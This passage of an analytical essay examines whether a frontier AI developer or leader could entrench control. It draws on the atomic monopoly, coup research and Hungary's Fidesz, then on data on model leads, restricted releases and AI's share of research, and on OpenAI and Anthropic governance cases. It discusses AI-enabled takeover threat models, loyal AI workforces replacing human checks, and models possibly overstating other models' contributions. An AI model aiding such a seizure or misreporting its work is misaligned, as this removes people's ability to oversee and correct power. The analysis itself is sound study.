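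The Trust had cornered the cheap ore, which would have been enough to stop a competitor that had to make a profit, but Stalin's government was willing to pay for more expensive ore. It sent geologists all over the country and invested heavily in new mines, though most of its early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 it was mining enough to enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

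American intelligence analysts relied on the same assumption about ore. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Analysts were sure that the Soviet Union lacked uranium ore, despite evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity, but it could help the Soviet Union produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Because the analysts still believed the Soviet Union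 lacked the ore, they decided its nuclear programme must be going badly.

A government that restricts a rival's access to AI chips could make the same mistake. If it judges the rival's progress by the number of chips its controls should allow, it will miss smuggled chips, stolen methods and expensive substitutes. It also becomes less likely to believe reports that the controls are failing as it grows more confident in them.

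The monopoly also gave the United States less power than it appeared to. It provided a large capability lead but not a decisive strategic advantage. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) notes that in 1947 the Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers that could carry atomic weapons. A war plan from that year assumed at least 100 bombs, but the stockpile in June 1948 was barely fifty. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets, and they often had poor information about where the targets were.

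In June 1946, while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented its proposal for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, including the mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also had reason to dislike a plan that would stop its own weapons research while American scientists still knew how to build a bomb. Neither side could rely on the other's promises, and by the end of the year the plan had little chance of success.

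Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) recounts that in December 1947 the board evaluating the Bikini atomic tests reported that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman. Truman, who later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, never adopted the idea.

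An American attack on the Soviet Union might not have worked. In 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might strengthen the Soviet public's will to fight. The mistaken forecasts may also have helped keep the peace, because officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had less reason to hurry. Two prominent advocates of preventive war, the navy secretary Francis Matthews and General Orvil Anderson, made their case publicly in 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, and Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College for doing so.

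### Coups and the expectation of success

The plotters of a military coup have to win within hours or days, usually against a government with far more troops. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined how they do it, using data he compiled on 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. He also studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 more closely, distinguishing those that began among senior officers, middle ranks and ordinary soldiers.

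He found that coups succeed when the plotters can convince other soldiers that they are in control and certain to win. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and choosing the losing side is very dangerous, so each unit tries to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a government's popularity may not save it. Suppose a soldier thinks a coup will succeed with probability p, and would suffer a loss of 1 if she backed the losing side, whichever side that was. Her expected loss is 1 − p if she backs the plotters and p if she backs the government, so she does better with the plotters if p is above 50 per cent. How much she likes the government makes no difference, because her choice alone will not decide whether it survives.

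Davidson explained on the AXRP podcast how plotters can stage a coup with as little as a tenth of the army. They seize a radio station and important buildings, announce that the senior generals support them, and stop those generals from denying it. Sometimes they call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. Most of the army may still prefer the old government, but no unit can tell that the others feel the same way.

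By contrast, the Moscow coup of August 1991, to which Singh devotes a chapter, collapsed within three days. The plotters had left Boris Yeltsin free to denounce them in public. Once enough soldiers believe a coup has been decided, it is too late to respond, so a loyal commander who can speak to the whole army in the first few hours may matter more than several battalions that arrive the next day.

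Singh's design is stronger than a collection of stories because it includes statistical analysis. Sutton notes in a review of the book that this analysis uses both fixed and random effects, which help separate a tactic's influence from lasting differences between countries. But plotters who can hold a radio station may also be stronger in other ways, so the correlation cannot fully separate the effect of the broadcast from that of their strength. The interviews help because participants can describe what they believed at the time, though they already knew the outcome when interviewed.

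### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, changed Hungary's system of government without military force. In April 2010 it won 53 per cent of the party-list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which was enough to rewrite the constitution. It had not campaigned on a new constitution, so its opponents had little time to prepare.

Hungary's Fidesz government first targeted the institutions best placed to stop it. In July 2010 it changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges, so that nominations no longer needed the opposition's agreement. In November, after the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away the court's power to review most budget and tax laws. By the end of the year the country had a new media law and a Media Council made up entirely of Fidesz nominees with nine-year terms.

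Fidesz introduced its new constitution only after that, and parliament passed it in April 2011 after about a month. Later that year Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and in December it passed a new electoral law. All of this took about 20 months, and voters could not change the government until 2014. Courts outside the country were also slow. At the start of 2012 the government began forcing judges to retire at 62 instead of 70. The European Court of Justice ruled against this in November, but by then others had taken many of the posts.

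Long appointments extended Fidesz's influence. *Lezárult a NER újabb fejezete* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, describes the career of Péter Polt, a former Fidesz member who was chief prosecutor from December 2010 to June 2025. During that time, a number of cases that embarrassed the party came to nothing. Parliament then made him head of the Constitutional Court, less than a year before Fidesz lost power.

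Fidesz won again in 2014, when 45 per cent of the vote gave it two-thirds of the seats, and in 2018 and 2022. In April 2026 it lost to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, despite what Priebus (2026) describes as media bias, an unequal share of state resources and an electoral system designed to favour incumbents. The system favoured whichever party came first, and Fidesz had relied on remaining in first place. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz took 67.8 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza took 70 per cent with the same share of the vote in 2026.

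The election is weaker evidence that such arrangements are fragile than it might seem. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats, five more than it needed to amend the constitution and about 60 other laws on important state institutions. With six fewer seats, Magyar would still have been prime minister, but he would have needed votes from other parties to change those laws. He would also have faced a president and a Constitutional Court that his opponents had chosen.

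With the larger majority, he could act almost as quickly as Orbán had. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reported that parliament voted 139 to 6 in July to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok. The same amendment barred anyone over 70 from the Constitutional Court, and 444 reports that its changes will replace five of the 15 judges. Fidesz, which had restricted the court's power to review amendments in 2013, challenged this one, but the court said it had no power to review it.

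Outside review was slow again. In May, Sulyok appealed to the Venice Commission, an international body that advises on constitutions. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper sympathetic to Fidesz, said the commission's opinion was expected in December, almost five months after Sulyok had left office. The article also objects that a new 12-year limit on serving in parliament will affect half the MPs of Fidesz and its allies, but none of Tisza's.

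Infostart's *A Fidesz-frakció nem vesz részt az új alkotmánybírák megválasztásában* (2026) reports that Fidesz now accuses Tisza of seeking exclusive power. Sadurski is friendlier to the new government but thinks it is too early to tell whether using Fidesz's methods against Fidesz will be good for democracy.

Péter Magyar wants a new constitution that successive two-thirds majorities cannot simply rewrite. According to Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary*, the government will draft the text, with advice from a 40-member council that includes ten appointees of the governing party, Tisza. A constitution that is hard to change would restrain a future leader like Orbán, but it would also protect whatever Tisza had put in it. A referendum to confirm the constitution would give voters some control over its contents, and the government says it intends to make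 one possible.

Orbán's system was not fully entrenched, because voters removed him and their representatives are taking it apart without more harm than the country can bear. But removing him took four elections and a record turnout. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) also predicts that the institutions he left behind, the remaining bureaucracy and dependence on imported energy will limit how much Magyar can change and how fast.

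### Business pioneers and missing failures

Companies have tried to preserve an early lead far more often than governments have. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three ways a company can do this. It can stay ahead in technology, through patents or because its costs fall as it gains experience. It can acquire scarce inputs, locations or factory capacity before rivals do, as Groves tried to do with uranium. Or it can win customers who would find it expensive or risky to switch.

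Lieberman and Montgomery also explained how pioneers lose their advantage. Followers can copy a product for less than it cost to develop, and they can wait to see what customers want. A new technology may make the pioneer's factories obsolete, and managers who have invested heavily in the old technology are often slow to give it up.

Early statistical studies suggested that pioneers usually kept a large share of their markets. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis challenged this in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). The earlier studies left out companies that had failed, and many relied on managers at the survivors to say whether their own firm had been a pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead used records from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and on average pioneers held about 10 per cent of the market. Companies that led their markets early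 in a category's growth did much better, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

Leaving out failures exaggerates the value of moving first. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest hold 20 per cent of their markets, the average for all pioneers is 10 per cent. A researcher who looked only at survivors would report 20 per cent and overestimate the value of moving first by a factor of two.

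Evidence about seizures of power has the same weakness. Singh's data include failed coups, which is a strength, but a plot that its leaders abandoned, or that the police broke up before it started, is much less likely to appear in any list of attempts. The success rate among recorded attempts therefore overstates a new plotter's chances. Evidence about gradual entrenchment has the opposite bias, because a takeover that no one noticed or resisted may go unrecorded. Groves wanted to keep the Trust's figures secret even from American citizens, in case they tried to profit from the information. A company that quietly failed to corner the supply of some material might also leave no public record.

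For these reasons, and because famous cases are unrepresentative, we cannot use these cases to estimate the probability that an attempt to entrench control over AI would succeed. They are more useful for showing how advantages are lost, and the losses have something in common that AI could change.

### When the collaborators are machines

All of these leaders depended on large numbers of people who could leave, refuse or talk. The Soviet Union learned about American atomic research from spies. Coup plotters can fail if one general broadcasts his opposition. Competitors learn a company's methods by hiring its employees. Magyar was an insider before he challenged Orbán, so Fidesz fell to the kind of threat that theories of ruling coalitions emphasise, one from within the elite.

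If AI replaces these people, as Forethought fears, leaders will also have less need to justify their actions. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who dismantle checks on their power today have to keep giving justifications their supporters can accept. History may therefore make lasting control look harder than it would be for someone with an obedient AI workforce. It is a better guide to the near future, when a leader would still need many people.

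AI could also have helped the United States use its nuclear monopoly more effectively. In 1947 the country had the bomb but lacked the trained crews, target information and organisation to fight a war with it. A developer that made a breakthrough in AI could use its systems to work on such problems almost immediately, although it would still have to wait for physical resources such as aircraft and uranium.

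Robot armies might behave very differently from Singh's soldiers. One trained to refuse unlawful orders would not change sides because of a radio broadcast, so a coup based on bluffing could fail. A plotter whom the army was trained to obey would not need the broadcast. In either case, the important decision would come when developers train the systems or the government buys them, perhaps years before any crisis. Opponents who waited for tanks to appear in the streets would be too late.

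An official's loyalty to a party can give way to the law, to public opinion or to concern for his own future. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that Sulyok, an Orbán appointee, said he had no choice but to approve the legislation because he respected the letter of the law. If Orbán had left behind an administration run by AI systems loyal only to him, Magyar could have won the same election and passed the same amendment, but he would still have needed someone who could make those systems comply.

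## Measurements of leads, access and computing power

Nobody can measure entrenchment directly, but test scores, release dates and company accounts give some idea of how long one developer stays ahead, who may use its best systems, and who owns the chips that run them.

### How long anyone stays in front

The fullest record of leads comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch AI explains that a single benchmark eventually stops being useful because the best models get nearly everything on it right. A statistical model uses the available results to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the AI models together. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released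 in August 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new results arrive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch's data from the early summer of 2026, but slightly above it in the September data that Epoch used to study the trend. The two models are effectively tied, and whether the lead changed in June depends on which version of the data is used.

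For anyone worried about entrenchment, a bigger problem is that Epoch counts models, not companies. When OpenAI replaces its own best model, OpenAI is still in front. Epoch's September data contain 13 record-setting models since September 2024, and OpenAI made ten of them. Counting by company gives much longer spells:

| Company in first place | Model that took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|
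| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | At least 84, to 1 September |

OpenAI was in front for 94 per cent of the time between o1-mini and Fable 5. Its position was more durable than you would expect from a median of seven weeks, but it was not necessarily far ahead. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best model from any other company in the data was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, about six points behind. OpenAI had reached Opus 4.7's level only eleven weeks earlier.

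### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. These open-weight models matter for entrenchment because their developers cannot take them back. If they are nearly as good as the leader's models, customers and governments have an alternative.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the older leader, rather than close enough that chance could explain the difference. The average gap was eight points on Epoch's index. When the index launched, five points corresponded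 roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so eight points would let the leader handle tasks about three times as long.

A different index gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier.

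Open models lag further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings that they trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and by about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known public benchmarks, which would make the general figure of four months too low. Six months is still a short lag, and later in October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model at cyber tasks, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

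Estimates of the gap between the United States and China disagree more sharply. In data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

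Part of the disagreement comes from the units used to measure the lead. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, despite American limits on exports of advanced chips. It scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, 3 per cent below the leader, Fable 5, at 162.5. But the index's scale is arbitrary, and a percentage of it can make any gap look small. American models had passed Kimi K3's score in early March, so by Epoch's method it was more than four months behind at release. By 1 September no Chinese model in the data had beaten Kimi K3, and the gap had grown to six months. Units cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Stanford found changes of leader where Epoch found none.

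The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. The online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* concerns an evaluation that an American government centre published in May 2026. One participant thought that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and that the model did worse on tests it had not seen. He added that a less charitable reader could object that only the American government could run some of those tests.

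Leads this short would make entrenchment harder. Viktor Orbán's party took about 20 months to make its main changes to Hungary's institutions, which is longer than any gap in Epoch's data. A developer that needed that long would spend most of that time facing competitors whose AI was as good as its own had been at the start. Its customers could switch to those competitors, and regulators could hire advisers who used another company's models.

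These measurements do not rule out entrenchment, because a developer could use a six-month lead to secure contracts or official posts that outlast it. The current figures also come from a period of fairly steady progress, and a leading developer waiting for an intelligence explosion would look much like any other leading developer until the explosion began.

### What public scores leave out

All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. The effect on the measured gap between two companies depends on how long each waits to release its models. Suppose the leader uses every new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its models at once. A public gap of four months then means a real gap of seven. If both wait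 three months, the real gap is also four months.

Waiting to release a model widens the gap between a developer and everyone outside the industry, whatever its competitors do. With a three-month delay, auditors, journalists and legislators would be using AI three months older than the developer's. A company could therefore have a modest lead over its rivals and a larger one over the people meant to oversee it.

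Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first judged it too dangerous to release. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the model's successors, the company distributed it under strict limits from early April 2026. Partners that Anthropic selected could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing, but the public had no access to a model of this class until Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, about two months later.

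Those two months were longer than the typical leader's time at the top of Epoch's index. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview, so they don't show whether OpenAI was ahead that spring. If the preview was already better than GPT-5.5 Pro, the third OpenAI lead listed in the table ended in early April, though the public record doesn't show this.

There was good reason for the restriction, because a model that finds software flaws can help both maintainers and attackers, and giving maintainers access first lets them make repairs before attackers can use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a later spike in vulnerability disclosures, which is consistent with the partners finding and reporting flaws but could have other causes. Forethought recommends much the same order of access, but with several parties monitoring it, whereas here the developer chose the users.

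The arrangement became permanent in a milder form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with version 5.1, describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), when version 5.2 came out on 9 November, organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

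Anthropic suspended access to both models after their launch in June and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. This is some evidence that a frontier developer's control over access is not entrenched, at least against its own government.

OpenAI adopted a similar division in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cyber capability. It limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI made this decision itself, under its own safety rules, and planned to widen access later.

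| Capability | Who could use it | Who decided | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic | From early April 2026, about two months before the public release |
| Claude Fable 5 and later versions | The public, with safeguards | Anthropic, subject to government directives | Since 9 June 2026, with a suspension |
| Claude Mythos 5 and later versions | Approved organisations | Anthropic, subject to government directives | Since June 2026, with a suspension |
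| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber features | A small group of testers | OpenAI | From September 2026 |

These restrictions have already lasted longer than the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities. By October anyone could download a model as good at cyber tasks as the closed frontier had been in March or April, around the time Project Glasswing began. Each capability therefore stays exclusive for about half a year, but approved users keep a lead of roughly that length as long as they receive each new version first. Followers may also find it harder to copy leading models. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers.

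### Sudden on one test, steady on average

How sudden AI progress looks depends a good deal on the measure. Since September 2024 the highest score on Epoch's index has risen in almost a straight line, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for older models that did not reason at length before answering. If five points still correspond to one doubling in the length of task that models can complete, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months. At a steady rate like this, a fixed lead in months is always worth the same multiple in task length. Up to the summer of 2026, public models showed no sign of the accelerating growth that would make a short lead decisive.

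Models released two months apart can perform very differently on a single test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

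That is a big change in two months for a network's defenders, because an attacker who gets halfway may do limited damage, while one who finishes controls the target. Most public bodies also take much longer than two months to respond. A legislature that commissioned a study of the risk when Opus 4.6 came out would probably not have received it by the time Mythos Preview arrived.

The underlying improvement could have been quite gradual, though. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will finish about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 96 per cent it will finish about 27 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 72 per cent. Small gains in reliability produce large gains in results when a task has many steps, as seizing control of an institution would. A leader or its opponents could therefore misjudge how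 close an AI system was to being useful for such a plan, even if they were tracking its general capability accurately.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. A test network also differs from a real company, where staff notice alarms and respond. The result is good evidence that a capability appeared within two months, but weaker evidence about what it would achieve outside the laboratory.

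### How much research AI already does

An intelligence explosion would start inside a developer's own research department, so outsiders must rely largely on what developers choose to measure and publish. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1 per cent in February. On its face, this is the steepest trend described here.

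It is also one of the least certain. Anthropic defined the measure and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overstate how much another model contributed, and a shift in its standards could raise the share even if nothing changed in the laboratory. The series also covers only six months.

The more important evidence is that Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress while Claude's share of the work rose more than 26-fold. These findings can both be true because Claude leads only 26 per cent of the work. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to remove half of the work. The real effect could be smaller if people spend time checking what Claude did or waiting for chips to run its experiments, and larger if Claude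 also speeds up the work that people still lead.

The same calculation shows why the trend still deserves attention. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent it would go twenty times as fast. The model of Chan and colleagues, in which progress accelerates without more chips, applies once AI does all the research. A quarter of the work is a long way from that. As AI's share grew, research would speed up modestly for most of the way and then very sharply near the end.

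Figures for coding are higher and easier to misread. *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*, an article on the Romanian news site StartupCafe, reports that Anthropic says AI writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code under engineers' supervision. If research consisted only of writing code, the company's progress should have sped up far more than it did. Researchers still need time to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

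Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, use would grow 64-fold in six months. A researcher who runs twice as many agents does not necessarily learn twice as much, but the growth does suggest that researchers find the agents worth the computing power, which they could otherwise spend on experiments.

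An oversight body would learn most from comparing the share of automated work with the pace of progress. If the share rises while the pace stays steady, something else is holding research back. If both rise together, the feedback loop might be starting, and a public index would not show it until the developer released the resulting models.

### What shares of computing power mean

Ownership of compute is much more concentrated than leadership in models, and it changes more slowly. The shares that Stead and Hobbs report for Nvidia, TSMC and the three big cloud companies each measure control over something different, so adding them up would not show that one group dominates.

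Nvidia's 83 per cent is a share by value, so it depends on prices. Suppose one company sells chips for $80 billion, and another spends $20 billion making chips of the same total capacity for its own use. The seller has 80 per cent of the market by value but only half of the computing power. Google designs chips for its own data centres, so Nvidia's share of the world's AI capacity may be lower than its share of spending. Epoch AI therefore uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate computing power, electricity use and spending separately for many types of chip. Secret purchases and chips that companies make for themselves are harder to trace in these records than ordinary sales.

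TSMC builds chips to other companies' designs and sells them to those companies, so its share is a poor guide to who will use the chips. The share does give TSMC the power to delay a customer for years. That power is most useful to a government that can give TSMC orders, and least useful to a frontier developer, which has no direct control over the factories.

Data centres are the clearest case of one company owning computing power that another uses. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own platforms. Someone trying to entrench control through Anthropic's models would therefore depend partly on three much larger companies, one of which, Google, competes directly with Anthropic in models. This dependence lets those companies put pressure on Anthropic, although any one of them that cut it off would send business to the other two.

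Customers can afford small amounts of AI research work, but would struggle to buy as much as a frontier developer can produce for itself. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's day, so a day's work costs at most about $20. A regulator could buy a thousand such days for $20,000, which is cheap for an investigation, though it would get the version with the public safeguards. Chan and colleagues' low estimate of OpenAI's capacity was the equivalent of 2 million researchers, and buying that much work from Fable 5.2 would cost around $40 million a day. Even a government willing to spend that would need the owners of the data centres to turn other customers away.

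## Case reports from companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

A company's founding documents give certain people the power to overrule its chief executive, but whether they can use it usually becomes clear only in a dispute. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board stayed in charge and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details.

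More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with few employees. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Altman, the staff and the investors came out of this stronger, while the board kept its legal power over the chief executive but lost much of its practical power. That outcome doesn't make it a planned seizure of control, since the employees had ordinary reasons to object to Altman's firing. The board had barely explained its decision, many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and some simply thought Altman was good at his job.

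It is still unclear how serious the board's grounds were. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, and his conduct had not required his removal. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

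The case complicates the argument about human leverage, because the employees' ability to leave protected a leader from the people meant to oversee him. If AI systems had been able to do the employees' work, the threat to leave would have mattered little and the board might have won. But the board would have needed those systems to follow its instructions rather than Altman's, and a developer's chief executive normally has far more influence over that than its part-time directors.

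### The Foundation's powers

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated mission against shareholders' returns. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the change followed months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general, and that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. The foundation's stake was roughly a quarter of the company, worth $130 billion at the time. It controls the company without a majority of the shares because it has a separate right to appoint and remove directors.

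The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company's directors would consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

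On paper, these powers are stronger than those most companies give anyone outside management. But when the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Replacing the company's directors would have required nearly all of the Foundation's directors to vote themselves off the company's board. Sharing directors has an innocent purpose, since two boards with different members could easily work against each other. But it offers little protection if the people on both boards are mistaken or are themselves seeking control.

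Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the Trust so that they would eventually elect a majority. The Trust is further removed from management than OpenAI's Foundation, but its powers are less secure in one respect. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

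| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Almost all its directors also sat on the company's board at the start |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safety measures and stop a release | It relies on the company for information about its models |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Enforce the promises OpenAI made to them | They have to discover a breach first |
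| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect a share of directors designed to reach a majority | A supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust |

None of these bodies has faced a test like that of November 2023, in which staff and investors were united against it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

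As a result, the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. The law gave Musk three years to sue over that claim and two for unjust enrichment, and he sued in 2024. He argued that he had not grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. According to SFist, he testified that thinking somebody might steal your car is not the same as having it stolen.

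He lost, but anyone who opposes a gradual change faces the difficulty he described. A court may reject an early lawsuit because nothing has happened yet, and a late one because the change happened too long ago. The time to challenge the change can therefore run out before anyone has argued about whether it was lawful.

OpenAI says it created a for-profit company because a charity couldn't raise enough money to build frontier AI. Its lawyers presented evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need major investors. The need for money is a sufficient reason for the change, whatever else OpenAI's leaders may have wanted.

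The restructuring is still legally reversible. Musk has said he will appeal, and the verdict left open a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money. The attorneys general are better placed than Musk to force changes, because they negotiated the terms. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the time of the verdict, and a court that reversed the restructuring would have to treat everyone who had invested on the new terms fairly. The structure becomes harder to reverse as the company grows, even if nobody is trying to entrench it.

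### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began as a disagreement over a contract. The best record of it is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

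Anthropic's terms already allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

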